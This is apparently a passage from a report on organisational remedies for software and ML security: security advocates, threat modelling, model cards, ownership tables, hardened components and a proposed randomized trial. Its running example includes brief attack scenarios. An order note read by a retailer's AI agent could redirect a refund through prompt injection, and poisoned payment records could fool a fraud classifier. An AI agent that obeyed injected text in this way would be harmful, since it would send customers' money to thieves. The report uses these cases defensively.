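Other research suggests that knowing about security often isn't enough to make developers write secure software. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 20 students wrote code to store passwords. The researchers told only half of them that the passwords had to be secure. Students who understood the security concepts did not always write secure code. For *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2018), Assal and Chiasson interviewed 13 professional developers. One had recently taken a course on web security and tried out some testing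 tools, but he had not used them on his own software because security was not a priority in his job. He said he could "get away with" security bugs, but not with bugs in a feature.

*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) followed a software team after outside consultants had tested its product, reported the flaws and trained the staff. The team understood security better afterwards and dealt with the reported flaws, but it did so as part of stabilising the product and went on developing new features as before. Its members agreed that something should change but defended the way of working that prevented it, so a second training course would probably not have helped them much.

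### Bringing security engineers and developers together

A security expert on a development team can explain a danger in terms of the code the team is writing that week. Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021) studied such a team in *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning*. A doctoral student worked as an engineer at a software company three days a week for eight months and kept notes. One of the team's engineers had a strong background in security, and management had encouraged him to push for safer practices.

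The team's practices improved, which the researchers attribute to engineers seeing how security knowledge applied to their own products. In one code review, for example, the security engineer noticed a possible misuse of an encryption library, and the flaw turned out to be able to exhaust the program's memory. But management had ordered a more secure development process two months before the student arrived, so that order may have contributed as much to the improvement as the engineer did.

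Having the engineer in the team did not solve every problem. After more than 18 months there, he still lacked some detailed knowledge of how the products worked, and his proposals did not always fit them. Management asked the team to install a scanner that looks for known flaws in outside libraries. When the scanner began blocking engineers from merging code, the team turned it off by default and opened a separate ticket for the flaws.

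Similarly, an engineer who moved into the retailer's ML team could help with the refund check almost immediately, since it is an ordinary limit on what a program may do. To help with poisoned payment records, he would first have to learn how the classifier uses them and what normal records look like. Evidence from ordinary software therefore applies well to ordinary and adapted controls, which make up most of the published catalogues, and less well to ML-specific ones.

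Few companies have enough security engineers to put one in every team. A cheaper arrangement is to recruit security advocates, developers who promote security among their colleagues and keep in touch with the security team. Advocates might also improve how developers see the security team. In *DASP* (2022), a study of how companies adopt security practices, security specialists said that most developers see the team as the bearer of bad news. Developers were willing to adopt new practices if they could shadow a specialist and learn how security issues are handled.

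*Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, has the largest dataset on advocates, covering assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. The median company had 800 developers, six people in its central security group and no advocates. Companies with more security specialists (advocates plus the central group) had adopted more of 73 listed security activities, with a correlation of 0.69. This explains about 48 percent of the variation, which is the square of the correlation, rather than the 69 percent given in the article.

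This correlation is weak evidence that advocates make software safer. Weir and colleagues counted the activities that companies adopted, not the flaws in their software. At least two of the 73 activities consist of recruiting or training advocates, so having advocates itself accounts for part of the correlation. Larger companies also tended to adopt more activities. Groups of advocates do not always last, and many of the companies assessed more than once had created or abandoned one between assessments. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes a company that restarted its programme and still could not keep its members.

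AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, trains product team members who volunteer as Security Guardians to check their team's work before a security engineer reviews it. The company reports that these reviews produce 22.5 percent fewer medium and high severity findings and take about 26.9 percent less time, but it does not explain how it calculated the figures or what it compared. Teams with a keen volunteer may have written safer software anyway. Reviewers may also find fewer flaws because they spend less time looking.

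### Joint threat modelling and security documentation

Threat modelling means working out what an attacker might want from a system, how the attacker could get it and what would prevent that. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes a study that taught a threat modelling method in one hour to staff of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems, and followed the results over 120 days. The paper reports that 20 of the 25 participants regularly used the method in their work after 30 days, while TechBeacon, a technology news site, puts the number at 23. TechBeacon also reports that in four months the organisation blocked an additional 541 intrusion attempts, caught attempts to hijack five privileged accounts and found three server vulnerabilities.

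Few studies of remedies follow participants for this long or record attacks at all. The number of blocked attempts is hard to interpret, though, because it also depends on how often attackers tried. The three server flaws are better evidence because they existed whether or not anyone attacked. The participants all worked for a security organisation, so the study did not test the main attraction of joint threat modelling, which is that it combines what different professions know. At the retailer, the application developer knows that the agent reads order notes, and the fraud investigator knows that thieves redirect refunds. In an hour together, they might realise that a note could redirect a refund.

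Documentation can pass on such knowledge without a meeting. A model card is a short, standard document that describes a model's purpose, training data and performance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes adding a security section covering the likely attackers, the source of the data, protections built into the model, query limits and the results of any security tests. A security engineer who read in the fraud classifier's card that nobody had tested it against evasion would at least know to ask about it.

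The paper did not test the proposal, and it describes several difficulties with it. The person filling in the card may not know the answers and may leave gaps or enter false information. A public card could also help attackers. Many developers don't fill in even the existing sections. The paper cites a study in which fewer than half the models had a model card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations.

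### Naming an owner

The survey link between settled accountability and dedicated controls does not show that naming an owner would help. The retailer could still find out quickly whether any of its controls lack one, with a table that fits on a page. The application developer, the payments lead and a security engineer would each fill in a copy without consulting the others. Their combined answers might look like this:

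| Control | Who builds it | Who tests it | Who acts if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the training cluster off the internet | ML engineer | Security engineer | Security operations analyst |
| Log the agent's tool calls | Application developer | Security operations analyst | Security operations analyst |
| Send refunds only to the original card | Developer's copy: payments lead. Payments lead's copy: application developer | Blank in all copies | Customer-service manager |

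The third row shows the missing control. The developer assumed that the payment service would reject a redirected refund, and the payments lead assumed that the agent would never request one. A manager filling in the table alone would probably have entered one of their names, and the misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed.

The same table can easily turn into paperwork. Before an audit, somebody might put the CISO's name in every empty cell. The payments lead might accept the refund check but get no time to build it, or the developer might leave the company while the table still lists him. Some existing measures have this weakness. Two indicators in the UK Health Security Agency's standard *Security champions* (2025) give a team the top rating if its advocate is named, trained and engaged, and attends security meetings at least monthly. A team could meet both even if its refund check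 did nothing. A better table would have a column for the latest test, with an entry such as "3 November: asked the agent to refund a different card; payment service refused".

Release approval gives an owner some power, because a product can't launch until someone has signed off on its security. AWS requires a security review before any new service launches. These reviews became a bottleneck when its product teams grew faster than its security staff, so AWS created its Guardians programme. Many companies define checkpoints without enforcing them. In the assessments that Weir and colleagues analysed from 2015 to 2020, 88 percent of companies had identified security checkpoints in development, but only 43 percent enforced them and tracked exceptions.

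A maturity model rates how systematically an organisation carries out its security practices. *MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) proposed one for machine learning, with 19 practices and three levels for each. One practice is making models harder to attack. A company reaches the first level if its teams do what they can case by case, the second if it has a standard procedure for every model, and the third if it builds this protection into training from the start. The maturity model was a prototype that the researchers still planned to try out with companies. Such a maturity model could help the retailer notice a practice it had never considered, but a high level would not prove that the retailer's fraud classifier resists evasion, because a company can apply a weak defence systematically.

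Outside auditors are less likely than the retailer's own staff to accept an entry in a table just because they know who wrote it. The audit is most useful if they also test the control, for instance by requesting a refund to another card. But the consultants Poller and colleagues observed tested a real product, and the team still went back to its old routine. An audit therefore needs someone inside the company with the authority to change how the team works.

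### Hardened components instead of training

Perhaps most developers should not need security expertise. After their penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop demanding "secure development" and instead supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call.

There is a strong case for secure defaults. A course has to reach every developer, and each of them has to remember it under deadline pressure. Suppose a company has 500 developers, 90 percent attend a course and 80 percent of those apply it. That leaves 140 who don't, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of their applications. A secure default such as PyTorch's restricted loader can protect those applications too. A few specialists can maintain it, and when they fix a flaw, every application that installs the update benefits. It can also protect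 independent developers who have no security team.

Ready-made components have their own problems. Some of the developers Assal and Chiasson interviewed trusted their frameworks completely, and it was unclear whether anyone had checked that the frameworks were secure. Members of another team ignored their framework's recommended practices and worked around its features because they preferred their own way. A platform supplier can reduce both problems with testing and good design.

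A supplier's controls are more limited when the right access depends on the business task. A sandbox can stop the retailer's agent from contacting unknown servers, but it has to let the agent reach the payment service to do its job. No supplier can know in advance that this retailer accepts returns for 30 days, or that a manager must approve a refund above 200 dollars. Eykholt and colleagues themselves recommend access rules that take into account who the user is, how sensitive the data is and what the current task requires, and someone at the company has to supply that information.

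Detailed rules are also easy to get wrong. The personal assistant OpenClaw has lists of permitted actions for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which list takes priority. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may weaken their protection by mistake, and that an automatic audit may not detect the error because the policy is valid but isn't what the user meant.

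A supplier could still do most of the work by selling a refund component that blocks every payment until the retailer has filled in the permitted destination, the maximum amount and the daily total. The application developer could fill in those fields without understanding prompt injection, but would need to ask the payments staff for the values. The component would replace much of the training, but not the conversation with payments staff or the need for an owner.

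### A trial that could test a remedy

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* suggests evaluating its proposed security section by making it compulsory for some of a company's employees. Testers would then attack systems documented with and without the section. The same method could work for other remedies, provided that the teams that go first are chosen at random. If managers choose, they may pick the teams that already care about security.

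The trial should assign whole teams instead of individuals, because colleagues share what they learn. One group could take a security course, another could fill in a table naming an owner for each control, and a third could carry on as usual. If a company refuses to withhold a remedy, it can introduce it in stages, randomly choosing which teams get it next every three months. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison. The analysis would have to account for the date of each test, since models and attacks change a lot within a year.

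Penetration testers who don't know which group a team is in would attack each system before and after the remedy, with the same number of days and the same access. They should use some new attacks in the second round, so that a team can't do well just by repairing what they found in the first. The main result would be the number of serious weaknesses, and the second would be the time from the testers' report to a repair they have confirmed. The calculation of repair time must include weaknesses still open at the end, because otherwise a team that fixes two easy flaws and ignores a hard one would look fast.

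Such a trial needs more teams than most companies have. Suppose that 60 percent of teams without the remedy have at least one critical weakness, and that the remedy would cut this to 30 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of teams needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39.

Two groups would need nearly 80 teams and three would need nearly 120, so several companies would probably have to take part. Counting all serious weaknesses and adjusting for the first test should reduce the number of teams somewhat.

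The researchers should also measure what each remedy is supposed to change. A short test before and after the course would show whether developers learned anything, and asking team members separately who owns each control would show whether they agree. Comparing these answers with the number of weaknesses would help show whether knowledge or responsibility was the main obstacle.

The researchers should also report how much time each remedy takes. Suppose a course takes 160 hours of a team's time and prevents an average of one serious weakness per team, while an ownership table takes 12 hours and prevents one for every two teams. The table would then take 24 hours per weakness prevented, so it would be the better place to start even though the course prevents more. The results should also include launch delays and how often a new control wrongly denies refunds to honest customers.

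Some controls protect more than one team. If a team in the ownership group gets a refund limit added to the payment service, the limit also protects every other agent that uses the service, including agents in the comparison group. The trial would then underestimate the benefit, so teams that share a service should receive the remedy at the same time.
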